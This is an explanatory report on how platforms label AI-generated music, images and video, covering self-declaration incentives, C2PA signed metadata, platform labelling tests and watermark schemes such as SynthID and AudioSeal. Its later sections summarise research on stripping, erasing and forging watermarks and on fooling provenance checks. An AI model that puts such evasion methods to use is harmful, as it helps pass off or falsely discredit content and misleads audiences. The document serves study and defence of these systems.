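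YouTube can impose a much larger penalty by suspending a creator from the Partner Programme, which affects all their income from the programme and not just the income from one video. Suppose a label would cost a creator $20 and a suspension $1,000. The formula then gives a minimum detection rate of 20/1,020, or about 2%. However, YouTube reserves suspension for creators who consistently don't disclose, so a first omission may lead only to a label. The threat also does little to deter someone with a new account and no income to lose. Michael Smith, who spread his songs over a huge number of invented artist names, could have lost most of those names without much damage.

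At Apple, q may be fairly high for fully AI-generated songs if the in-house technology works as well as Schusser suggested. P is less clear, because neither Alston nor Stereogum's *Apple Music Will Also Now Label AI-Generated Songs* (2026) mentions a penalty for leaving out a mandatory tag. Apple has penalized stream manipulation, and Schusser attributed a 60% fall in fraud to those penalties. That is Apple's assessment of its own policy, and manipulated plays are easier to define than a "material portion" of AI. Still, the figure suggests that the companies delivering music respond when misconduct costs them money.

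Platforms can't just raise the penalty P until everyone is honest, because detectors make mistakes. A musician who truthfully declares no AI use but gets flagged anyway would lose L + P. A penalty large enough to make up for a weak detector would therefore harm wrongly flagged people the most.

### How much a label costs with listeners

L depends partly on the platform's rules and partly on how audiences react. In the November 2026 survey for Deezer, 72% of music streaming users wanted to know when their platform was recommending fully AI-generated music, and 41% wanted to be able to filter it out. If all of them did so, a labelled track would lose about two fifths of its potential audience. But 61% said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, so a label might also attract a few plays.

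The 41% in the Deezer survey is at best a rough indication of L, because people often don't do what they tell surveyors they would do, and a survey cannot separate dislike of the label from dislike of the music. An experiment could separate the two by randomly assigning listeners to hear the same recording with or without the label, then comparing their ratings and skip rates.

By Apple's figures, more than a third of the tracks delivered to Apple Music in April 2026 were fully AI-generated, but AI music accounted for less than 0.5% of listening. Apple was not yet showing its tags to listeners, so labels can't have caused the low share, and most of these tracks had few listeners to lose by being labelled.

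Fraudsters have little reason to care how audiences react to an AI label, because bots generate their plays. Declaring AI use would hurt them only if the platform used the declaration to withhold payment or examine the plays more closely. This is a serious limitation of self-declaration, because Deezer found that most streams of fully AI-generated music on its service were fraudulent.

As more AI tracks are labelled, listeners can also be more confident that an unlabelled track is not AI. If 100 of 300 newly delivered tracks are fully AI-generated, roughly the proportion at Apple, and none are labelled, a track picked at random has a one in three chance of being AI. If half of the AI tracks are labelled, 50 of the 250 unlabelled tracks are AI, so the chance for an unlabelled track is one in five. If 90 of the 100 are labelled, it is one in 21.

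A listener is therefore right to trust an unlabelled track somewhat more once some other tracks have labels. But it would be a mistake to treat the missing label as proof of human work, since that would be wrong one time in five in the first case. Apple made the same mistake in its data when it originally treated a missing tag as meaning no AI.

As more uploaders declare AI use, a missing label becomes better evidence of human work, and so more valuable to someone hiding AI use. This raises L, so the platform needs better detection or a larger penalty to keep the remaining uploaders honest.

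### What only the maker knows

The best argument for asking uploaders to declare AI use is that, for many songs, platforms have no other way to find out. Deezer claims that its detector can identify fully AI-generated music from generators such as Suno and Udio. But if a songwriter takes a melody from an AI model and a band records it in a studio, the recording may contain nothing for a detector to find. A detector also can't determine whether the singer or a chatbot wrote the second verse. The people who made the song can say in a few seconds whether AI contributed to the melody or the lyrics.

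In the model, q is close to zero for this kind of partial use, so no realistic penalty would force anyone to declare it. Declarations can still work if L is also small, which supports Spotify's choice to attach no penalty to AI Credits. A platform that wants detailed and honest answers about backing vocals and lyrics probably has to avoid punishing people for them. For fully AI-generated songs, L is high because platforms want to restrict them, but detection is also more practical. One declaration form can cover both cases only if the consequences depend on the answer. A single "Made With AI" label for everything above the "material" threshold risks discouraging people who used AI for only part of a song from declaring it.

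Even honest musicians may not remember months later which tool produced which part of a track, particularly if several people worked on it. The law firm Venable (2026) argues for recording AI use while the music is being made, inside the digital audio workstation, the program musicians use to record and edit. The workstation could log which models someone used, who contributed and which material was licensed. DDEX's existing standard for passing on information from studio sessions already provides much of the groundwork. Such a log would help musicians who want to report their AI use accurately, but it would be less effective with uploaders who generate a finished song on a website without ever opening a workstation, or who delete the log before sending the file.

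## Signed metadata and labels on social platforms

Content Credentials, the signed metadata that Suno now attaches to its downloads, let the company behind a generator include a statement of origin with the file, so a platform doesn't have to rely on what the uploader says. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from images and videos on social networks.

### From the generator to the label

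The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, maintains the standard. C2PA (2025) and the group's explainer describe the process. For a video from OpenAI's generator Sora, it works roughly like this:

1. OpenAI's software writes a manifest, which is a set of statements about the video. One statement has to list actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a field called digitalSourceType shows whether a generative model performed them. The manifest can also list "ingredients", such as a source picture or the prompt.
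2. The software computes a hash, a short code calculated from the bytes of the file, and adds it to the manifest. If anyone changes the protected bytes, the file no longer produces the same hash.
3. The software signs the manifest with a private key. A certificate links the key to OpenAI, and C2PA keeps a list of the authorities it trusts to issue such certificates.
4. The software embeds the manifest in the video file.
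5. When someone uploads the video, the platform can look for a manifest, check the signature and certificate, recompute the hash and compare it with the recorded one.
6. If everything matches, the platform can read digitalSourceType and show a label.

Platforms decide whether to show users a label based on signed metadata. Adobe's Andy Parsons told Indicator, a publication about digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

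Some AI labels rely on unsigned photo metadata in a format from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. The format has the same source-type field as the signed metadata. Meta AI marks its pictures this way, according to IPTC. Anyone with a metadata editor can change or delete the tag.

### What a valid signature proves

If all the checks succeed, the platform can confirm who signed the manifest and that neither the manifest nor the protected part of the file has changed since signing. C2PA acknowledges that the checks don't show whether the manifest's statements are true, and leaves it to the audience to decide how far to trust the signer.

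Even this limited guarantee has gaps. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., 2026) describes how Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another tool reported it as invalid. Neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The C2PA specification does not require checking tools to look for revoked certificates.

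The same team replaced the timestamp on a signed image, and the tools did not detect the change. They also changed the location stored in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which leaves that information outside the hashed part of the file so that people can remove it for privacy. An image from a pilot programme of the Arizona Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 but failed it a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Expired certificates partly explain such failures. C2PA addresses expiry with a trusted timestamp, which the signer has to add before the certificate expires.

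These weaknesses matter most for labels that mark content as real. Since October 2024, YouTube has used C2PA data to label some videos as "captured with a camera" (Tubefilter, 2024), and someone passing off an AI video as real footage would have good reason to forge that label. The weaknesses matter much less for labels that disclose AI, because someone who wants to hide that a video came from Sora can delete the manifest instead of breaking the cryptography.

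*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that deleting a manifest would stop working only if platforms treated a missing one as suspicious. For that to be fair, nearly every camera and editing program would have to add manifests. C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials, and adds that the group doesn't want a two-tier system. Most genuine photographs currently have no credentials, so a platform that treated missing credentials as a sign of AI would mostly flag honest people.

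### Where the record gets lost

Some generators never sign their output. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues tested ten popular tools in September 2026 and found valid Content Credentials in files from six. Files from Luma, a picture and video generator, had a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal that the team could find. Meta AI used only the unsigned tag, even though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. A company can also sign only some of its output. In October 2025, the version of Sora for software developers added no credentials, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). By September 2026, a video that Rijsbosch and colleagues made in OpenAI's developer playground had them.

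People can remove credentials by accident. When a writer for The Decoder saved a Sora video with the download button, the credentials stayed in the file, but when he right-clicked and chose "Save as", they were lost. A screenshot also loses them because it creates a new image without the original metadata. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists re-encoding and "most upload paths" as other ways credentials are stripped.

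Platforms strip signed metadata because they rarely show the file they received. They make resized and more compressed copies, which look much the same but consist of different bytes, so the hash in the original manifest no longer matches. A platform could write and sign a new manifest that declares the changes, but most drop the old one without replacing it. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to keep such data where feasible.

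A platform can read a video's manifest before it makes its copies, so it can still label the video even if it strips the metadata from those copies. But if someone downloads the labelled video and posts it on another network, the second network usually gets a file with no provenance metadata. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own test posts and found most of the original signals missing. Only TikTok consistently added new C2PA metadata to content it had labelled, and YouTube did so for some posts.

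### Recovering a lost manifest

C2PA keeps another copy of the manifest in an online database in case the original is removed from the file. The generator hides an identification number in the picture or sound as a watermark. If a platform receives the file without its manifest, it can extract the number and use it to retrieve the stored copy. If the watermark is missing too, the platform can compute a fingerprint, a compact code based on how the content looks or sounds, and search the database for similar ones. Fingerprint matches are approximate, so C2PA recommends that a person review them.

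A recovered manifest is often weaker evidence than an embedded one. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), a report from C2PA co-founder Microsoft, considered 60 combinations of results from checking a file's manifest, watermark and fingerprint. Only 20 gave high confidence. In those, either the file still had a valid manifest with a matching hash, or its watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file.

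The watermark route works fully when someone has deleted the metadata but left the picture unchanged. Compression by a social network, probably the most common way to lose a manifest, changes the hash, so the result is less certain. Young and colleagues advise against showing such lower-confidence results to the general public.

That is sensible advice for confirming that a news photograph is unaltered, but an AI label doesn't need an exact match. If a watermark leads to a manifest from Sora, the video very probably came from Sora, even if someone later compressed or cropped it. The main risks are that someone copied the watermark onto real footage, or that AI changed only a small part of the picture.

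There is also no single database to search, because C2PA leaves storage to whoever wants to run it. In September 2025 its members were still discussing how a platform could find the right database for a given file. The watermarks seem to hold up reasonably well on social networks. When Rijsbosch and colleagues checked their downloaded posts, the signals that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools detect had survived, but most of the metadata had not.

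### What the platforms say they label

Rijsbosch and colleagues recorded the policies of four platforms in August 2026:

| Platform | What creators must declare | What triggers an automatic label |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, but not images | Meta's AI tools; industry-standard signals in the file |
| TikTok | Realistic-looking scenes or people that AI generated or significantly edited | TikTok's AI effects; C2PA metadata |
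| YouTube | Photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered | YouTube's AI tools; C2PA metadata; an internal detection system |
| X | Nothing, although creators can add a label | X does not say |

TikTok and X show all their labels directly on the post. Instagram and YouTube show some labels only in the description, which takes a tap or two to open.

LinkedIn displays Content Credentials when a file has them, according to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026). Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* that Pinterest reads metadata and uses classifiers to look for AI images without markers. Its users can also ask to see fewer AI images, according to PYMNTS's *Social Media Overhaul Platforms to Separate AI Content*.

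Some of these promises are well over two years old. TikTok began labelling automatically from Content Credentials in May 2024, Tubefilter reported.

### What they labelled in tests

In October 2025, The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had valid credentials, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed anything, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in the video's description. One clip isn't enough to estimate how often platforms fail to disclose AI-generated content, but this one should have been easy to identify because it came from a well-known generator and was uploaded with its metadata intact.

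Indicator ran a larger test around the same time, publishing 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the highest share, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

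IPTC worked out the likely reasons for many of the misses. LinkedIn read C2PA metadata but not the IPTC tag, so it caught everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta AI. Pinterest read both formats but couldn't handle the more complex manifests that Google writes. LinkedIn and Pinterest each missed content from one of the three generators, which would explain why they got the same score. Instagram seemed to read only the IPTC tag. In these cases the metadata was still in the file, but the platform didn't read it.

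In the newest test, which covers more generators than earlier ones, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten tools on 21 September 2026 and checked for labels 24 hours later. All the files showed a hyperrealistic person walking down a street. The researchers uploaded only the eight videos to YouTube. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

| Generator | Machine-readable signal | Instagram | TikTok | X | YouTube |
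|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | C2PA, SynthID watermark | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Grok | C2PA | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| CapCut | C2PA | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| OpenAI | C2PA; SynthID on the image | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Adobe | C2PA | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Runway | C2PA, SynthID watermark | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | – |
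| Meta AI | IPTC tag | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | – |
| HappyHorse | Other metadata | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Kling AI | Other metadata | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Luma | None found | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| **All** | | **14 of 17** | **10 of 17** | **7 of 17** | **5 of 8** |

Signing clearly helps, since across all the rows the platforms labelled 28 of 38 uploads with valid C2PA credentials (74%) and 8 of 21 without them (38%). They still missed about a quarter of the signed uploads, and some of the misses are hard to explain. TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata, yet it labelled neither of the OpenAI files. YouTube had labelled all the OpenAI content in Indicator's March test but missed the OpenAI video in September. Conversely, Instagram and YouTube each labelled a Luma file in which the researchers found no machine-readable signal, so they must have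 used something else, perhaps a detector or the visible watermark.

Instagram improved the most, from 14% in March to 82% in September. The two tests used different files, but Instagram also labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used. Five is a small sample, but at the March rate Instagram would be very unlikely to label all five by chance. TikTok at first labelled only its own tool's output, then a third of the test posts, and then 59%. YouTube's change from about half to five out of eight is too small to mean much. LinkedIn and Pinterest weren't part of the September test.

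These scores include labels that viewers may never see. Six of Instagram's 14 labels and one of YouTube's five appear to have been only in the description. If so, 29 of the 59 uploads (49%) had a label visible without tapping.

Test uploads are also close to a best case, because the researchers posted the generated files unaltered. For a more realistic picture, Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 500 posts that the four platforms had recommended to new accounts. Among the 400 found with keywords such as "war", "police" and "politician", they identified 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or manipulated content that a viewer could take for genuine. Only 14 (33%) had a platform label. The people who posted the others may have stripped the metadata, edited the file or used a generator that doesn't sign its output, but the data can't show which.

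The annotators counted a post as AI only if they saw clear signs, so the 33% applies only to AI posts that experts could recognise. They missed five posts that the platforms had labelled as AI, which suggests that metadata sometimes reveals AI content that a careful viewer can't recognise.

Earlier figures for ordinary posts are patchy. In a 2025 audit of search results, AI Forensics found labels on about half of the AI content on TikTok and 23% on Instagram, but the Instagram figure comes from only 13 posts. Creators added most labels in that period. In the larger collection of 10,722 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues gathered in August 2026, creators had added only about 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok, so most labels there are now automatic.

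### Meta's "Made with AI" label

A platform can also mislead people even when it reads metadata correctly. In May 2024, Meta began labeling content "Made with AI" based on industry-standard signals in the files, according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, which presents Meta's own account. Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on their ordinary pictures.

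One of them was Pete Souza, a former White House photographer. He had uploaded a photo of a basketball game that he took on film about 40 years earlier, according to The Verge's *Instagram's 'Made with AI' label swapped out for 'AI info'*. Souza suspected that using Adobe's cropping tool and flattening the image had triggered the label. Meta found that even minor AI edits were enough to trigger it.

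On 1 July 2024 Meta announced that it was changing its "Made with AI" label to "AI info" (PetaPixel, *Instagram Changes 'Made with AI' Label to 'AI Info' After Widespread Backlash*, 2024). Users can tap the label for more details. Meta said the old wording hadn't always matched people's expectations or given enough context (Engadget, *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*).

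In many of these cases the metadata were probably accurate. Editing software had recorded the use of an AI tool, and Meta labeled the picture as if AI had made it. The "AI info" label avoids that false statement, but viewers learn less from it because it can appear on both a lightly retouched photograph and a completely generated one.

Young and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit this confusion by using an AI tool to change an insignificant detail in a genuine photograph. The tool attaches accurate, correctly signed credentials. If a platform then shows only a short AI label, viewers may dismiss a real event as fake. Young and colleagues recommend showing which part of the picture changed, ideally next to a thumbnail of the original. A C2PA manifest can hold that information, but few viewers can look it up once the platform has stripped the manifest.

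Creators often have no formal way to contest a wrong label. Gao and colleagues studied the policies of 40 platforms in spring 2025 and found an appeal process for human-made work mislabelled as AI on only two, Pinterest and Vimeo. YouTube doesn't let creators change labels based on C2PA metadata, which is partly reasonable because signed metadata are good evidence that somebody used an AI tool. But the photographers who complained about labels in 2024 objected that the tool had done very little to their photos.

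## Watermarks and how well they survive

A watermark is part of the picture or sound, so it can survive the screenshots and re-encoding that strip signed metadata from a file. But it holds much less information than a C2PA manifest, and a detector can only estimate whether it is there. How reliable that estimate is depends on how the file was changed between the generator and the platform.

### Putting the mark in

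SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks for AI-generated images, video, audio and text (Rijo, *Explaining SynthID*, 2026). The image version uses two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder (Gowal, Bunel et al., *SynthID-Image*, 2025). The encoder marks a finished picture by changing its pixels very slightly. The decoder scores how likely any picture is to contain the mark.

Google trains the encoder and decoder together. In each round, the encoder marks some pictures, and software distorts both marked and unmarked ones, for example by cropping or compressing them. The decoder then has to identify which pictures are marked. Over many rounds, the encoder learns to hide the mark where these distortions don't destroy it, within a limit on how much it may change the picture.

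The mark can also hold a payload, a string of bits that might identify the model or the company using it. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, holds 136 bits. Designers have to trade off payload, robustness and quality, because a longer or more robust mark is harder to keep invisible.

AudioSeal, from researchers at Meta and elsewhere, does something similar with sound. One network produces a very quiet signal of the same length as the recording, and software adds the two together (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024, *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*). Training favours a signal that follows the recording's loudness, because people don't notice a faint sound under a louder one in the same frequency range.

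AudioSeal's detector estimates the probability that each sample is watermarked, at 16,000 samples per second of audio. By default, a recording counts as marked if the average probability is above 0.5. If only one second in ten has the mark, the average is about 0.1 and the recording counts as unmarked, even though the detector has located the marked second almost perfectly. A platform looking for one AI-generated verse in a human song would have to use the per-sample probabilities.

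SynthID-Image adds its mark after the picture is finished, so Google can use one system for all its image models. Other designs build the mark into generation. *MusicMark* (2026) does this for the music model ACE-Step, and reports that it damages the music less than adding a mark afterwards. But a built-in mark only works with the model it was designed for, so a platform may need a new detector for each model.

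### From matching bits to a verdict

Suppose a mark has 100 bits, the detector knows which bits to expect, and it flags a file as marked if at least 75 of them match. In an unmarked file, each bit has an independent one-half chance of matching. The probability of 75 or more matches is the sum of C(100, k)/2¹⁰⁰ for k from 75 to 100, which is about 2.8 in ten million.

If someone compresses a marked file so heavily that the detector reads each bit correctly only 70% of the time, an average of 70 bits match. That is below the threshold, and only about one marked file in six is still detected. The table shows how quickly the detection rate changes with bit accuracy, and how it differs with a threshold of 65.

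| Bit accuracy | Files that pass with 75 matches | Files that pass with 65 matches |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no mark) | 0.00003% | 0.18% |
| 60% | 0.12% | 18% |
| 70% | 16% | 88% |
| 80% | 91% | Over 99.9% |

The lower threshold's much better results come with many more false positives, which becomes a problem when a platform checks everything it receives. San Roman and colleagues use the example of a platform that handles a billion recordings a day. If nearly all of them are unmarked, a threshold of 75 would mistake about 280 for marked recordings by chance, and a threshold of 65 about 1.8 million.

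The arithmetic relies on two assumptions that tend not to hold for real detectors. One is that the bits from an unmarked file behave like fair coin flips. Gowal and colleagues warn that they usually don't, so the true false positive rate can differ from the calculated one. Their alternative is to compare a file's score with those of many files known to be unmarked. If the file scores higher than all n of them, the estimated probability that an unmarked file would score that high is 1/(n + 1). Estimating a probability as low as 3 in ten million this way would take more than three million unmarked files.

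The other assumption is that distortion affects every file equally. An average bit accuracy of 70% could also mean that half the files have 90% accuracy and the other half are at chance (50%). About half the marked files would then pass, rather than one in six. Average bit accuracy, which many studies report, is therefore only a rough guide to how many files a platform would catch.

Text has no pixels or sound waves in which to hide a signal, so a text watermark influences the choice of words. In a well-known scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, the software uses the preceding text to divide the model's vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before each token, meaning a word or part of a word. It then nudges the model towards green tokens. A detector repeats the division and counts them. If T is the number of tokens, G the number of green ones and γ the share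 of the vocabulary on the green list, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

With half the vocabulary on the green list, a text of 200 tokens with 130 green ones has z = 30/√50 ≈ 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high. A text of 20 tokens with 13 green ones has a z of only 1.3, which about 13% of unmarked texts would match or exceed. Both texts are 65% green, so the difference is due to length, and the test is far less useful for a product review than for a book.

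Some speech generators also work with tokens, which stand for short pieces of sound, and a similar test can detect watermarks in their speech. *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026) reports p-values, the probability of a signal at least that strong in unmarked speech. With the speech model CosyVoice3, a baseline method had a p-value of 0.034, too high to count as a detection at a 1% false positive rate. The paper's own method had a p-value of about 5 in 100 trillion.

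### Ordinary handling

The best published results for images come from Google's tests of its own watermark, SynthID-O. Gowal and colleagues marked 10,000 photographs and subjected them to 30 common changes, including compression, cropping, rotation, filters and added text. They set the detection threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%. At the harshest setting of each change, the detector found 99.7% of the marks, compared with 83.4% for the best competing method. When several changes were combined, it found 98.1%, compared with 56% for the closest competitor.

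Google chose the changes and trained its system to withstand such changes, so the comparison may make SynthID look better than it is. But the result fits the finding by Rijsbosch and colleagues that watermarks mostly survived on social networks. Modern watermarks seem to work well for pictures that people simply post, save and repost.

Results for audio watermarks are less encouraging. In 2024, San Roman and colleagues tested AudioSeal on 10,000 watermarked and 10,000 unmarked ten-second clips of speech. It classified nearly all of them correctly after MP3 or AAC compression, and 99% after a 25% increase in speed. WavMark, an older scheme, also withstood compression but failed completely at the higher speed. AudioSeal was weakest against a filter that removes low frequencies, after which it classified only 61% of clips correctly. They report similar results for AI-generated music.

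These scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best threshold separately for each kind of edit. A platform doesn't know how a file was edited, so it has to use one threshold for all files. Gowal and colleagues criticise earlier watermark tests for this reason.

Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran a much broader test of nine audio schemes, with 22 kinds of distortion in 109 configurations. They used recordings of speech and of solo singing. The results differed sharply between kinds of handling:

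- After MP3 compression, AudioSeal and three other schemes kept a bit accuracy of at least 70%.
- After a change of pitch, every scheme fell below 60%, even when the audio still scored above 4 on a five-point quality scale.
- After a change of duration at the same pitch, most schemes fell below 50%, but three stayed above 80%.
- After someone played the audio through a loudspeaker and recorded it again from half a metre away, only WavMark and a scheme called Timbre kept a high accuracy. At 2.5 and 5 metres most schemes fell below 60%. This test used only five clips per scheme.

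Even the compression result is less reassuring than it sounds, because in the 100-bit example a detector would miss five out of six marked files at 70% accuracy and all but about one in 840 at 60%. These figures don't apply directly to the real schemes, which use marks of different lengths. AudioSeal also has a separate output for whether a mark is present, which may still work when the message is unreadable. That could explain why it did well at higher speed in Meta's test but lost its message after time-stretching in the later one.

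Pitch and speed changes are common in music. People often post sped-up and slowed-down versions of songs on TikTok, mostly because they like the sound. If these edits erase the watermark, the platform misses an AI song that nobody was trying to hide. Speed changes were still difficult for every audio scheme in a newer comparison, *NeuMark* (2026).

Researchers have reported conflicting results even on cropping. Wen and colleagues found that WavMark survived cutting well and AudioSeal did not. In *CRAW* (2026), which introduces a rival scheme, WavMark scored below 0.05 out of 1 wherever the cut was. AudioSeal scored 0.995 after a cut in the middle or at the end, but only 0.10 after a cut at the beginning. WavMark's detector has to search through the audio for the start of each message, so the details of that search may account for some of the difference. A platform would be unwise to choose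 a scheme based on either set of results without testing it on its own uploads.

Full songs are another gap in the evidence. A solo voice from a singing dataset is not much like a finished track, where an AI-generated vocal may be mixed beneath human drums and guitars. *MusicMark* comes closer to real use. It changes the vocal as a cover version would, keeps much of the accompaniment, and then cuts the result. Its built-in mark survived these edits better than marks that software added after the music was generated.

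The newest work deals with neural codecs, which compress sound into a compact code and then use a neural network to generate a new waveform that sounds the same. Conventional compression, by contrast, discards details of the original waveform. According to *NeuMark*, schemes such as AudioSeal and WavMark do well against ordinary edits but degrade severely after neural compression. AudioSeal had scored 98% against one such codec, EnCodec, in the 2024 test, but its designers had based their own networks on EnCodec's design.

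Training watermarks to survive neural codecs helps only partly. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) found that marks trained to survive either Mimi or SNAC also survived several older codecs, but that training on one of the two did not protect against the other. The method in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) worked with EnCodec and one codec not used in training, but failed with another. These failures matter little as long as streaming services use conventional formats such as AAC. If services switch to neural codecs to save bandwidth, they could unintentionally erase many marks from their own catalogues, so they should check for marks before converting a file.

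### Deliberate removal

A watermark's ability to survive accidental damage is weak evidence that it can survive a deliberate attack. One example is StegaStamp, an image watermark from 2020. In Google's test, it survived every kind of added noise and compression but left more visible flaws than any competitor. It was also a target in "Erasing the Invisible", a competition at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference.

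*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) describes a contest in which entrants had to remove watermarks from images without spoiling the pictures. In one track they knew which algorithm had made the marks but not its settings, and in the other they knew neither. The score combined the share of marks that a detector still found, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with the loss of image quality. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) reports that the team that came fifth out of 65 removed the marks from all 150 test images with little loss of quality.

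People may not need specialist tools either. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) compared UnMarker, a program designed to remove watermarks, with general image models on Tree-Ring, a watermark built into image generation. The detector still found 18% of the marks after one version of UnMarker and 56% after GPT-4o. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that is now old, had therefore erased almost half the marks, and anyone could use it for ordinary picture editing.

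Wen and colleagues put watermarked audio recordings through voice conversion, in which a model produces the same words or tune in another voice. Bit accuracy fell to about 50% in every scheme they tested this way, the same as guessing. Sound quality dropped by varying amounts, but the best converter still scored 4.04 on the five-point scale. Voice conversion is also a normal step in making some AI songs, such as "I Run", so a musician might remove a watermark without knowing it was there.

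An attacker's chances of defeating a watermark depend heavily on access to the detector. When San Roman and colleagues attacked Meta's AudioSeal with full access to its detector, they increased the error rate by around 80% while the audio still sounded good. Without that access, they had to damage the recording noticeably to increase it by 50%. They concluded that a company can publish its training code but must keep the detector's internal settings secret. AudioSeal is available to researchers as a finished model, so a company relying on it would presumably need to train a private version.

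Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark "strong" if an attacker with realistic computing power cannot erase it without significantly reducing quality. They proved that no watermark, even a secret one, can be strong if two assumptions hold. The first is that the attacker can judge whether an output is still a good response to the original prompt. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and that a long series of these changes can reach nearly any other good response.

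The argument is roughly that an attacker who keeps changing an output, rejecting any change that reduces its quality, will eventually reach a good output almost unrelated to the original. Most good outputs have no watermark, because otherwise the detector would constantly flag human work, so the final output is probably unmarked. The attacker doesn't need to know how the watermark works, and more capable AI makes it easier both to change the output and to judge its quality.

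The theorem sets an important limit on what developers can promise, but it is less damaging in practice than "impossible" suggests. It does not show that removal is easy, and it guarantees the attacker only a work that answers the prompt equally well, not the same work. That difference may matter to someone who wants to pass off a particular AI-generated song as their own, but it would not have mattered to Michael Smith, who needed thousands of interchangeable tracks for his bots.

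Google has accepted this limit. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible, and aim to make attacks too expensive to carry out on a large scale. They also point out that a company can update its detector at any time, but cannot change the marks in files already in circulation. Wen and colleagues are more pessimistic about this limitation and doubt that audio watermarks can offer lasting protection. They are mainly concerned with copyright, where a mark has to last for decades. A platform that checks a new song on the day it arrives needs the mark to last only a few days or weeks.

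### Marks on human work

A platform that misses a watermark leaves an AI song unlabelled, and one that detects a forged watermark may label, demote or remove a human's work. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes several published ways to forge image watermarks. Some transfer the signal from a watermarked image to a clean one, and others alter a clean image until it triggers the detector.

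*Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) presents an attack that can forge a watermark from a single marked image. Earlier attacks needed many marked examples or detailed knowledge of the watermarking scheme. According to the paper, an attacker could flood a detection system with false positives, which would make people stop trusting it.

Anyone can download a genuine news video, add a forged AI watermark and post the copy on a social network to make the footage look fake. A streaming service, however, checks the file that a musician's own distributor delivers, so a stranger can't add a watermark to it, although a dishonest collaborator could. The stranger could still upload a watermarked copy elsewhere and use it to accuse the musician of having used AI.

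A genuine watermark can also mislead, because an AI tool may mark an entire file after a small correction. The metadata behind Meta's "Made with AI" label can mislead in the same way. Google's public detector reports only that a file was probably "edited or generated" by AI, so a platform that withholds payment only from fully AI-generated music can't base that decision on the detector's result.

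Designers have some defences against forgery. SynthID's mark depends on the content of the picture, so a mark copied to another picture should fit badly. *MetaSeal* (2025) uses cryptography to tie the mark to what the picture shows. Gowal and colleagues also suggest that the company running a generator keep a compact fingerprint of everything the generator produces. A file would then count as AI-generated only if it had the right mark and matched a stored fingerprint. A real photograph with a forged mark would fail the second test because the generator never made it.

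This double check would suit cases where a platform wants to impose a serious penalty, but it requires the company to store a very large number of fingerprints and answer the platform's queries. For an ordinary label, the watermark alone is probably enough, as long as the uploader can contest it.

### Who can read which mark

Google opened its SynthID Detector website to the public in October 2026, after more than a year of limited testing. Kohli presents it in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (2026) as a way to identify content from Google's AI and its partners' tools. Users can upload an image, video or audio file. Rijo reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (2026) that the site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. Simons adds in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool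 is finally available for all* (2026) that support for Apple is coming.

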